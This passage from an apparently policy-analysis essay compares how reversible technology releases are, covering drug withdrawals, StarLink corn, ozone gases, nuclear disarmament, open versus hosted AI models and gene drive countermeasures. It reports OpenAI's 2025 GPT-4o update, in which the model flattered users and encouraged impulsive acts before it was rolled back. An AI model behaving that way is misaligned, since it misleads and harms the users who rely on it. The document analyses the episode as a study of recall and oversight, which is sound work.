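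Ritchie identifies four things that sustain a weapons programme. Materials are the equipment and facilities. Competencies include formal expertise and tacit knowledge. Meanings are the beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary or prestigious, and institutions are the organisations and routines through which people work together. If disarmament removes only the materials, the country still has staff who know how to replace them and leaders who may want to.

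Ritchie uses a scale that ranks degrees of disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo developed it in 2011 for VERTIC, a British research organisation. The scale runs from a state taking apart its warheads but keeping the components and everything else, to giving up the weapons and all means of producing them. Ritchie argues that the scale should go further, because a state with civil nuclear power or nuclear-powered submarines can rearm more easily than one without. Disarmament would be hardest to reverse if a state also limited or gave up its reactors and fuel plants, but the main nuclear treaties protect the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

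### The design is still in the library

There is direct evidence that a documented design can be rebuilt. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design with about three person-years of work. A modern team would have far better computers and machine tools, and would know from the start that a bomb is possible, which the Los Alamos scientists did not.

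Ritchie largely accepts the reply, writing that a state determined to rearm, whatever the time, difficulty and cost, "will probably be able to do so". Governments can therefore approach permanent, guaranteed disarmament but not reach it. The Livermore physicists produced only a design, however. A state that had a design from surviving documents would still have to obtain plutonium, machine it, and build and test a weapon.

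Losing skills, materials and organisations therefore makes rearmament slower and more expensive. The longer a programme takes, the more likely it is to lose political support before it is finished. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government has a one-in-five chance each year of abandoning its attempt to rearm, because of an election, a shortage of money or foreign pressure. A programme that needs one year then has an 80 percent chance of being completed, one that needs five years has a 33 percent chance, and one that needs ten has an 11 percent chance. A slow programme also gives other countries longer to discover it and respond.

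This works only against a state that has to start again almost from scratch. Designers retire within a few decades, but the plutonium in a dismantled warhead has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a disarmed state that stored its plutonium might lose the skills and keep the material that is hardest to replace. Ritchie describes the analysis as necessarily speculative because no established nuclear power has disarmed. The closest case is South Africa, which built a handful of bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

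### What makes withdrawal easier

| | Medicines | StarLink | Ozone-depleting substances | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people withdrew | 462 products | One corn variety | A family of industrial gases | No established arsenal so far |
| Time to notice the harm or fault | Median 8 years | About 2 years | Over 40 years | Known from the start |
| Time from then to withdrawal | Median 6 years to the first country | Weeks | 13 years to a treaty, decades to phase out | Not yet achieved |
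| Share recovered | 9 percent of products withdrawn worldwide | Over 99.9 percent of estimated exposure | 99.5 percent of substances phased out, and about a third of the excess gone from the Antarctic stratosphere | A small arsenal in South Africa |
| What remained | Sales elsewhere, injuries and deaths | Traces after 6 years | Gas in the air and old foam, exempt feedstocks | Designs, plutonium, civil reactors |
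| Known cost | Lost treatments and revenue | About $110 million to farmers, plus tests and recalls | $695 million for 2027–2029 in aid alone | About $69 million to relearn one material |

Central control made the biggest difference to how quickly people could act. Withdrawals worked best at the point in the supply chain that the fewest organisations controlled, such as the licence for a medicine, the sale of StarLink seed or the factories that made CFCs, and worst once the product had reached thousands of farmers or millions of refrigerators. But control has to cover everywhere people use the technology. Each country regulates medicines separately, and most withdrawals left the medicine on sale somewhere, whereas every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol.

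Traceability can partly make up for lost control. Nobody knew which farms' corn was in which shipment, but mills could still find StarLink by testing for Cry9C. Scientists can also measure banned gases in the air and compare the results with what countries report. The harm from a medicine is harder to trace, because liver failure has many possible causes. This may explain why StarLink, which may have harmed nobody, came off the market faster than drugs that had killed people.

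None of these technologies could spread far without human help. Corn came closest, but it still depended on farmers buying seed. The successful recalls are therefore weak evidence about technologies that multiply by themselves, such as a gene drive, or that anyone can copy perfectly at almost no cost, such as the parameters of an AI model. A recall that misses one copy in ten thousand is a success for corn, but it may only delay the spread of something that can reproduce.

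Substitutes mainly affect the reversal cost. Farmers could switch to another corn at once, and manufacturers developed replacements for CFCs, which made the phase-out affordable even though some replacements had harms of their own. A patient whose only effective drug disappears pays a much higher price. For nuclear weapons, governments disagree about whether anything else could deter an attack as well. (Whether a government will in fact use the control it has is partly a political question, which is separate from whether it could.)

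Persistence limits what the other factors can achieve. The ozone treaty had better control, wider membership and more money than the StarLink recall, but it will still take most of a century to have its full effect because the gases stay in the air. StarLink's handlers had lost track of the grain, but it was gone from the food supply, apart from traces, in about six years because people and animals eat corn. Planners judging how reversible a release will be should therefore consider how long its effects last before they consider the quality of the recall plan.

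These comparisons are suggestive at best. Four cases are too few to tell how much each of the five factors contributed, and a fifth case might change which factors seem most important.

### The cases that left no records

The record is also a biased sample of harmful releases, because Onakpoya and colleagues could study only medicines that had been withdrawn. If a drug causes a few extra heart attacks a year among elderly patients and nobody makes the connection, it stays on sale and is not among the 462 medicines in their study. There may be many such drugs, since Onakpoya and colleagues found that doctors rarely report suspected side effects. Their median time to withdrawal of 18 years covers only drugs that were withdrawn. The average for all harmful drugs must be longer, since some are never withdrawn.

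Studying only recorded attempts to withdraw harmful releases can greatly overstate how often such releases are withdrawn. If people notice and try to withdraw 20 of 100 harmful releases, and succeed with 16, the success rate is 80 percent among recorded attempts but 16 percent among all harmful releases.

The conditions that make recall easier also produce good records, so the well-documented cases probably make recall look more complete than it usually is. EPA can say that 99.99 percent of the corn tested negative because a cheap test existed and mills had to handle the grain anyway. The ozone figures exist because a treaty obliges countries to report and because scientists already had instruments at the South Pole. Successes also get more attention, since officials like to cite the Montreal Protocol and few people write histories of failed phase-outs.

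For a technology already in wide use, the recorded cases are more likely to overstate than understate how much people can recover. There is some bias in the other direction, because a company that finds a fault early and quietly takes back a few hundred units may leave no public trace, and spectacular failures can be as famous as successes. But these early, quiet recalls mostly involve products that have not spread far.

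## Can an AI model be withdrawn after release?

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer uses to turn a request into a response. A developer can release a model through hosted access, which means keeping the file on computers the developer controls and letting the public send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can instead release the same model with open weights, which means publishing the file so that anyone can download, copy and run it. This choice largely determines how reversible the release is.

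With hosted access, every user depends on the host's computers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can still do after such a release: update the safety filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. None of this works on a copy that someone else is running.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls open-weight releases irreversible because nobody can roll back all the existing copies. The host of a closed model can also fix it for all users at once, while people who run an open model may never install the corrected version.

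Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a released model can be partly suppressed. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish open models, can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers. Determined users can still get it from someone who kept a copy. How much harm a takedown prevents depends on how much each group would have caused. If nine in ten would-be misusers give up when the official download disappears, but the remaining tenth would have caused 80 percent of the harm, the takedown prevents only 20 percent of it.

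### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the update on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

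The episode lasted about five days, compared with a median of 18 years for the medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. OpenAI still had the old model and could switch all of ChatGPT's users back to it, so it did not have to trace or recall anything.

The rollback could not undo conversations people had already had. By OpenAI's account, the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that such exchanges can cause distress and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Restoring the old version would not have helped anyone who had left a job or a marriage that weekend with the model's encouragement.

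OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks. If the flattering version would otherwise have stayed in use for ten weeks, the rollback prevented roughly 93 percent of people's exposure to it. The share of harm prevented could be lower, since some people may have been hurt in the first few days.

The model's flattery was noticed quickly because anyone chatting with it could see the fault. OpenAI's tests before the launch had missed it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and launched the update anyway. A subtler fault, such as a tendency to write slightly insecure computer code, might have gone unnoticed for months, and the insecure code would have remained in other people's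 software after a rollback.

A developer can fully withdraw a hosted model only if its weights have stayed secret. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. If the weights were stolen, the model would be close to an open one, possibly without any of the precautions that developers take before publishing weights.

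### Microsoft's attempt to take back WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and Microsoft deleted them a few hours later. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team explained that it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. But 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

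More than two years later, in July 2026, one of these copies was still available. Its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month, though the number of people was probably smaller because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly. People were allowed to re-upload the model because the team had published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute the work and cannot be revoked by the owner.

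Deleting WizardLM-2 partly reversed its release. Microsoft no longer offered an untested model under its own name, and people who looked only on its official pages would not find it. But the withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, described a surge of interest from people who assumed that WizardLM-2 must be toxic. OctoAI kept its own copy running and arranged for another firm, Vijil, to do the kind of test Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 passed 98.3 percent of 9,900 prompts, compared with 89.5 percent for the model it was built on, which was also openly available.

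As with StarLink corn, there may have been little harm to undo. The case is good evidence that copies persist even when the developer acts within hours, but it is almost no help in estimating how much damage a dangerous model would do after a failed recall.

### Hosting first and opening later

A developer who hosts a model can publish its weights later, but a developer who has published the weights can't restrict the model to hosted access again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, regard this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing open models. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, produced the framework jointly.

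The two-period example shows how much the asymmetry matters. Suppose that publishing the weights brings the usual benefit of 4 in the first period and 20 in the second if the model is good. Hosted access brings only 3 and 15, because some people need to adapt the model or run it on their own computers, for instance to keep medical records private. A harmful model causes a loss of 100, and the chance of harm is still one in ten. Rolling back a hosted model adds a loss of 1 but removes 95 percent of the harm, so the unrecoverable loss *U* is 6. Taking down open weights also adds a loss of 1 but removes only 20 percent of the harm, so *U* is 81.

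| Choice | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 13.9 |
| Host the model now and never publish | 15.9 |
| Wait, then publish if the model is good | 18 |
| Host the model now, then publish if it is good | 20.4 |

Hosting first is the best choice here because it provides most of the early benefit and keeps open the option to publish. But this assumes that hosting reveals whether the open model would be harmful. Some misuse becomes possible only when people can remove a model's safeguards, which is much easier with open weights. If hosting reveals nothing about that kind of harm and the developer then publishes, the total falls to 11, which is worse than publishing at once.

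The Chinese company Moonshot AI followed this order with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model became available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October 2026, and that the company promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during those twelve days. That was longer than OpenAI needed to notice the flattery, but too short to notice a harm that develops over months.

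### Patches and pivots

Research on the economics of reversible releases has begun to cover AI companies. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that privately observes the technical and reputational state of its product, which changes partly at random. The company can reset this state in two ways. A patch, such as a retuned version of the same model, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to reverse. Customers estimate the state from imperfect test results and adopt the product once their estimate is high enough. The company controls how often it publishes those results.

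The company does best to wait while the state is between two levels, patch the product if the state falls to the lower level, and pivot if it rises to the upper one. On a scale of 0 to 100, for example, it might patch at 20 and pivot at 80. Patches and pivots each reset the product to a different state, and Buhai calls the result a two-rung release ladder. The company also announces short periods in which it publishes no results, around points where its options are almost equally good.

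Buhai proves that this ladder exists and is unique among strategies that depend only on the current state, provided that controlling the publication schedule costs little enough. A second theorem shows that debt does not affect when a company patches if a new owner could easily reverse the patch after a takeover. Debt can distort the timing of pivots, but the value lost is at most a new owner's cost of switching away from the least reversible step.

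Buhai proposes testing whether real companies behave like this by collecting release notes, test reports and safety notices. If the theory is right, companies should publish less, and less varied, information just before a major release. Published performance should settle at one level after patches and another after pivots, and debt should not affect the timing of patches. The theorems would still be true of the model even if the data contradicted all these predictions.

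Reversibility in Buhai's model depends on the company's own switching costs, with no separate term for harm to the public. The model's two rungs also fit the cases above imperfectly. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and reversed it within days. Once an AI model exists, publishing its weights costs as little as a patch, yet is less reversible than any pivot. In Buhai's model the less reversible step is also the more expensive one, which gives the company a reason to hesitate that a developer publishing weights doesn't have.

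### How much time does withholding buy?

A developer who withholds a model's weights controls only that model. Other developers may soon publish the weights of an equally capable one. The delay before they do is the lag between closed and open models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models with an index that combines many tests of ability. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

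Other overall estimates of open models' lag are slightly longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Open models may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

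The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the danger of misuse is one of the main reasons to withhold a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

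Suppose an open model would cause 10 units of harm a month for three years, or 360 in total, and a rival's open model would cause the same monthly harm once it appeared. If the rival is six months behind, withholding the first model prevents 60 units, a sixth of the total. If the rival is three months behind, withholding prevents 30.

Withholding a model also gives up less benefit, because people can get much the same benefit from the rival's model. A short lag before the rival's release therefore reduces both sides of the waiting rule and does not necessarily change which is larger. The lag matters more for learning. If researchers need a year to find out whether such models are dangerous, and a rival publishes one after six months, the developer who waited learns the answer too late to prevent most of the harm.

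Six months may be enough for defenders with early access to prepare, though some commentators conclude that withholding a model is pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this view of Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos. The measured lags start from the day a closed model reaches the public, but Raschka notes that companies may have had models with the same scores in private before then. A developer who holds back a model from the day it is finished may therefore gain more time than the measured lags.

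The lag also depends on what other developers decide. Each can argue that its own release adds little danger, because a similar model is already available or soon will be. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk, and warn that small increases can accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by one percentage point, the chance rises by ten points, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

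### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer who can't recall a model has to take more precautions before releasing it. Tse and colleagues searched an earlier framework, written mainly for hosted models, for safety measures that rely on the developer's ability to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Open models need substitutes for all of these. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits on how capable an open model may be in dangerous areas, because there is no host to stop a user who wants to misuse it.

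As a precaution, developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data. Users can remove the safeguards that make an open model refuse harmful requests, but it is harder for them to teach the model dangerous knowledge it never acquired. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

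*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise as training continued, and traced the increase to security material in two training stages. Before publishing the weights, the company removed this material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81 percent for the published version.

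The reduction is small. If harm were proportional to the success rate, the removal would cut a loss of 100 to about 90. With a one-in-ten chance of harm, the expected loss would be 9, more than twice the first-period benefit of 4, so waiting would still be better. The success rate would have to fall to about 36 percent before a permanent release did as well as waiting. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product.

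Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company says it aims not to publish weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in hacking. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But an open model is more dangerous than a hosted model with the same score, because the host can watch for attacks, block the attacker and withdraw the model if too many attacks get through.

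Testing is also a limited precaution. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained versions for harmful purposes to see how dangerous they could become. It reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test covers only the methods its designers thought of. Zhang cites computer scientist David Krueger's warning that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

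### What the law can reach

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that they include fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

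For a hosted model, this power could work almost as well as OpenAI's own rollback. The provider can switch off access for European users within days, though it may continue serving people elsewhere. A provider of open weights can delete the official download and stop offering the model, as Microsoft did with WizardLM-2, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded, even under threat of a large fine.

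*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release. The Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how both the Act and the Code deal with open models.

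Licence terms do not fill these gaps. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. A developer can sue a company that breaks the terms only if it can identify the company and a court will hear the case.

Legal restrictions could do more before the weights are public, but governments have been slow to create them. Zhang notes that official bodies in the United States and Britain have recognised limits on releasing advanced open models as one of the strongest possible safeguards, yet neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to impose them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but declined to impose one. In October, China proposed export controls that would cover AI technology for generating malicious software, but AsiaOne reported that the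 draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

The law might still suppress some use of the largest open models after release. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model at a useful speed takes many specialised chips. Most people would have to rent those chips, and a government could forbid cloud companies to run a particular model. Such a ban would not stop a state or a criminal group with its own hardware, and would do little about a model like WizardLM-2, which is about one-twentieth the size.

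## Can countermeasures and defences take the place of recall?

People who cannot recall a technology may still be able to protect themselves from it. For example, if an open AI model is good at finding software flaws, programmers can repair the flaws before an attacker uses them, even though the model stays in circulation.

In the waiting rule, a countermeasure works much like a recall, because it lowers the unrecoverable loss *U*. Suppose nobody can recall the technology in the two-period example, but a free defence would cut the loss from 100 to 35. The expected loss from releasing now drops from 10 to 3.5, which is less than the first-period benefit of 4. Releasing now is then worth 18.5, compared with 18 for waiting. If the defence costs 10 whenever people need it, *U* is 45 and the expected loss is 4.5. Releasing now is then worth only 17.5, so waiting is again better.

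The timing of payment also matters. A company pays for a recall only if its product proves harmful, but many defences have to be in place before anyone knows whether they will be needed. A planner who has to pay in advance should spend no more than 0.5 on this defence, because it raises the value of the best choice by only that much. Paying 10 in advance would cut the value of releasing now to 8.5.

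A recall can also end, as the StarLink testing did, while a countermeasure has to last as long as the technology can do harm. A well filter that costs 0.5 a year costs 10 over twenty years and 25 over fifty. With the fifty-year figure, *U* would be 60.

On the other hand, a countermeasure lets people keep using the technology. Suppose the loss of 100 is damage of 120 minus a continuing benefit of 20. A recall that costs 10 and ends 80 percent of use leaves damage of 24 and a benefit of 4, so *U* is 30. A defence that costs 10 and prevents 80 percent of the damage also leaves damage of 24 but keeps the whole benefit of 20, so *U* is 14.

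### Waiting to learn and waiting to build

A government may delay a release because it does not know whether the technology is harmful, or because it expects harm and wants protection in place first. Only the first reason involves quasi-option value, which comes from information that might change the decision.

Suppose everyone knows that a technology will bring a benefit of 4 and damage of 10 in each of two periods. Engineers need the first period to build a defence, which will cut the damage to 2 in the second. Releasing now is worth −6 + 2 = −4, and waiting one period is worth 2. Waiting is better even though there is nothing to learn and the quasi-option value is zero. Irreversibility doesn't explain the result either, because an early release would lose 6 in the first period even if the planner could withdraw the technology afterwards at no cost.

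Confusing the two reasons can lead an analyst to count the same loss twice. In the original example, the chance to learn is worth 10 to a planner who waits, and the defence that cuts the loss to 35 is worth 6.5 to a planner who releases without learning anything. A planner who waits for both does not gain 16.5, because someone who has already cancelled a harmful release has no use for the defence. (Gans's finding that discovering harm is worth less when defences are better reflects the same overlap.)

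Delaying a release to build a defence helps only if someone builds it, just as delaying for tests helps only if someone runs them. The harm must also be one that would otherwise arrive before the defence. In the original example, the harm comes in the second period, so a defence that takes one period to build would be ready in time even after an immediate release.

### How a gene drive works

Some of the most detailed evidence on countermeasures comes from gene drives, because researchers have built several countermeasures and tested them against drives in caged animals. An animal normally passes each gene copy to about half its offspring, but it passes a gene drive to more than half, so the drive can spread even if it harms its carriers.

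Many recent gene drives use Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide molecule that steers it to a chosen place. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent, Cas9 cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so the animal passes the drive to nearly all of its offspring. Suppression drives shrink a population, for instance by making females sterile, while replacement drives spread a trait, such as an inability to transmit malaria.

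Chennuri, Zapletal and colleagues wrote in *Repeat mediated excision of gene drive elements for restoring wild-type populations* (2024) that nobody had yet tested such a drive in the wild. That may change, since the news service SciDev.Net reported in *Malaria control* (November 2026) that gene-drive research is nearing Africa.

### Sending one gene after another

Nobody can round up a wild population of mosquitoes, so most plans for reversing a gene drive involve releasing more engineered animals. Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating strategies for reversing CRISPR-Cas9 gene drives*, modelled three kinds:

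- A resistant gene is a version of the target gene that the drive cannot cut.
- A reversal drive uses the original drive's Cas9 to cut out the drive and copy itself into the gap.
- An immunizing reversal drive carries its own Cas9 and replaces both the original drive and the wild gene.

In the model, resistant genes and reversal drives often failed to eliminate the original drive. Vella and colleagues compare the result to rock-paper-scissors. The drive spreads at the expense of the wild gene, and the reversal drive at the expense of the drive. The wild gene then regains ground because the reversal drive slightly weakens its carriers, and all three can persist indefinitely.

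A smaller release of the countermeasure sometimes worked better. In simulations, adding one reversal-drive animal for each animal already present took the population almost straight to a balance in which the original drive survived. When one was added for every ten, the original drive first became more common and then fell almost to zero. At that level, chance might eliminate it in a small population.

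The immunizing version eliminated the drive whatever the size of the release, but it also eliminated the wild gene and left Cas9 in the population. If copying sometimes failed and produced naturally resistant genes, these eventually displaced the immunizing drive too. Vella and colleagues concluded that none of the countermeasures was a "silver bullet".

### What happened in the cages

*Active Genetic Neutralizing Elements for Halting or Deleting Gene Drives* (Xu, Bulger and colleagues, 2020) describes two countermeasures built to work against gene drives in fruit flies. An e-CHACR disables the drive's Cas9 gene and leaves the rest of the drive in place. An ERACR deletes the drive and takes its place. Neither carries its own Cas9, so both stop copying themselves once they have disabled or removed the drive.

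*A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread* (Taxiarchi, Beaghton and colleagues, 2021) describes a countermeasure that does not cut DNA. The researchers gave malaria mosquitoes a gene from a virus that infects bacteria. The gene makes a protein that blocks Cas9. The gene drives they tested normally reached between 89 and 100 percent of offspring. In mosquitoes that also had the blocking gene, the drives reached about half, as an ordinary gene would.

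In *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (2024), D'Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues bred a healthier strain with the same protein and kept releasing it until the experiment ended, instead of only once.

| Countermeasure | What happened to the drive | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| e-CHACR in three fly cages (Xu and colleagues) | Disabled within about ten generations | The countermeasure in every fly, with disabled drives in some |
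| ERACR-2, the best replacement design, in fly cages (Xu and colleagues) | Gone within about six generations | The countermeasure in every fly |
| Blocking protein, one release, two mosquito cages (Taxiarchi and colleagues) | Still in 77–98 percent of mosquitoes | Populations laying 27 and 43 percent as many eggs as their first generation |
| Blocking protein, repeated releases, medium cage (D'Amato and colleagues) | Gone by day 180 | The blocking gene in 92–100 percent of mosquitoes |
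| The same, large cage (D'Amato and colleagues) | Still in 5–20 percent of mosquitoes | The blocking gene in more than 88 percent |

All of these countermeasures stopped the drive from taking over, but none restored the original population. In the fly and mosquito cages where the drive disappeared, nearly every animal ended up with another engineered gene instead.

ERACR-2's success probably overstates how well such a design would work elsewhere. In individual matings, ERACRs replaced the drive as intended on only about 31 percent of the chromosomes they targeted. They left it in place on about 24 percent, and most of the remaining chromosomes were so damaged that males carrying them died. A few matings produced fusions of the drive and the countermeasure that could still copy themselves.

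ERACR-2 did better in the cages partly because damaged chromosomes died out, and partly because of the gene the researchers had chosen. The drive turned flies yellow, ERACR-2 restored their normal brown, and brown females prefer brown males. A simpler version that did not restore the colour spread more slowly and never quite eliminated the drive. The ERACR cages also contained no wild flies, so they could not test the three-way cycle that Vella and colleagues predicted.

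How much harm the blocking protein prevented depends on what the harm is. Without the protein, both control populations in the study by Taxiarchi and colleagues died out, after six and eleven generations. If the harm is the loss of the mosquitoes, perhaps because other animals eat them, and is proportional to the loss of eggs, the protein would reduce a loss of 100 to 65, because the treated cages kept about 35 percent of their egg output on average. If the harm is the presence of the drive, the protein removed at most about 13 percent of it, because 87 percent of the mosquitoes still carried the drive on average. In both cases *U* is well above the break-even value of 40, even before counting the cost of breeding and releasing the mosquitoes.

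### From a cage to the wild

D'Amato and colleagues' model predicted that the blocking protein would remove the drive completely, but the results in their large cage, which held only 6.4 cubic metres, did not match that prediction. Mosquitoes died sooner and mated less often in the large cage than in the medium one, and the model matched the results only after the researchers assumed a much lower chance of mating. They had one treated cage of each size, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

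A blocking gene can stop the drive only if its carrier mates with a carrier of the drive. In simulations of the large cage, the blocking gene was therefore less likely to eliminate the drive when the population was bigger, and more likely when the drive was already common. An ordinary recall, by contrast, usually works best early. A government that waited until 75 percent of the mosquitoes carried the drive might have a better chance of eliminating it than one that acted at 15 percent, but much of the harm might have happened by then.

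A countermeasure can also limit later choices. Taxiarchi and colleagues point out that a blocking gene that barely reduces its carriers' fitness could persist and act as a barrier to any new drive that relies on Cas9. A country that used it against a faulty malaria drive might then be unable to release a better one.

Other countermeasures have similar after-effects. *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?* notes that releasing resistant animals produces an entirely resistant population rather than restoring the original one. The European Food Safety Authority cautions in *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* that a reversal drive may not fully repair the ecological effects of the first drive, even if it removes that drive.

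Some researchers are trying to make the drive remove itself. Chennuri and colleagues placed identical stretches of DNA on either side of a drive in fruit flies and added a second enzyme that cuts the drive. When the cell joins the matching stretches, it loses the drive between them and the normal gene works again. They confirmed this in about 4 percent of offspring. About another 16 percent had a normal gene whose origin they could not establish. The method needs no second release, but a 4 percent rate is far too low to restore a population.

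*A self-eliminating allelic-drive reverses insecticide resistance in Drosophila* describes another fruit-fly design, which cannot copy itself. It converts genes for insecticide resistance back to the normal form, then disappears if it weakens its carriers. In both cases the designers must build in the reversal before release, so neither method would help with a drive already in the wild.

Releasing unmodified animals may be enough to reverse some gene drives. *Modeling Medea gene-drive population replacement* (2026) examines Medea, a drive that spreads because mothers who carry it lose the offspring that do not inherit it. In the model, releasing wild females could bring back a mostly wild population, and adding wild males made this much faster, but males alone could not do it. Of these methods, this one comes closest to restoring the original population, but it would require releasing large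 numbers of females, which bite.

Scientists disagree somewhat about what this implies for a first release. *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives* holds that countermeasures should be mature before regulators approve any drive. Xu and colleagues, who built two of the most successful countermeasures, argue that the decision to release a drive should not depend on having one, because anyone worried about one engineered gene going wrong should worry more about adding a second. The two positions are compatible if regulators require a countermeasure before release but don't treat having one as a reason to release. Under the waiting rule, a planner should want a countermeasure available, but should not assume that *U* is much below *L* until someone has tested the countermeasure outside a small cage.

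### Whom does withholding delay?

Defenders may need an AI model itself to build their defences against it. If a model can find software flaws, programmers can use it to repair them and attackers can use it to exploit them. A developer who withholds the model from everyone therefore delays both the repairs and the attacks.

Commey (2026) modelled this choice in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency might steal the weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually cannot do any of these. The most capable attackers may therefore lose less time than the defenders.

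Commey assumes, for illustration, that well-resourced attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders need 1.43 years. One year into a restriction, an attacker would have a 61 percent chance of having found a substitute and a defender would have a 50 percent chance. An open release at the start would have raised both to 100 percent, adding 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

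That does not settle whether to release the model, because the attackers' smaller gain may matter more if each unit of attacking ability does more damage than a unit of defending ability prevents. Release also helps opportunists, such as criminals with little money or skill, who gain nearly the full 100 points because they have almost no other source. Commey finds that permanent restriction does best when this kind of misuse is severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes.

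### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give the model to chosen defenders first and publish it later. Commey calls this a defender-first window. It gives them a real head start only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. The chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

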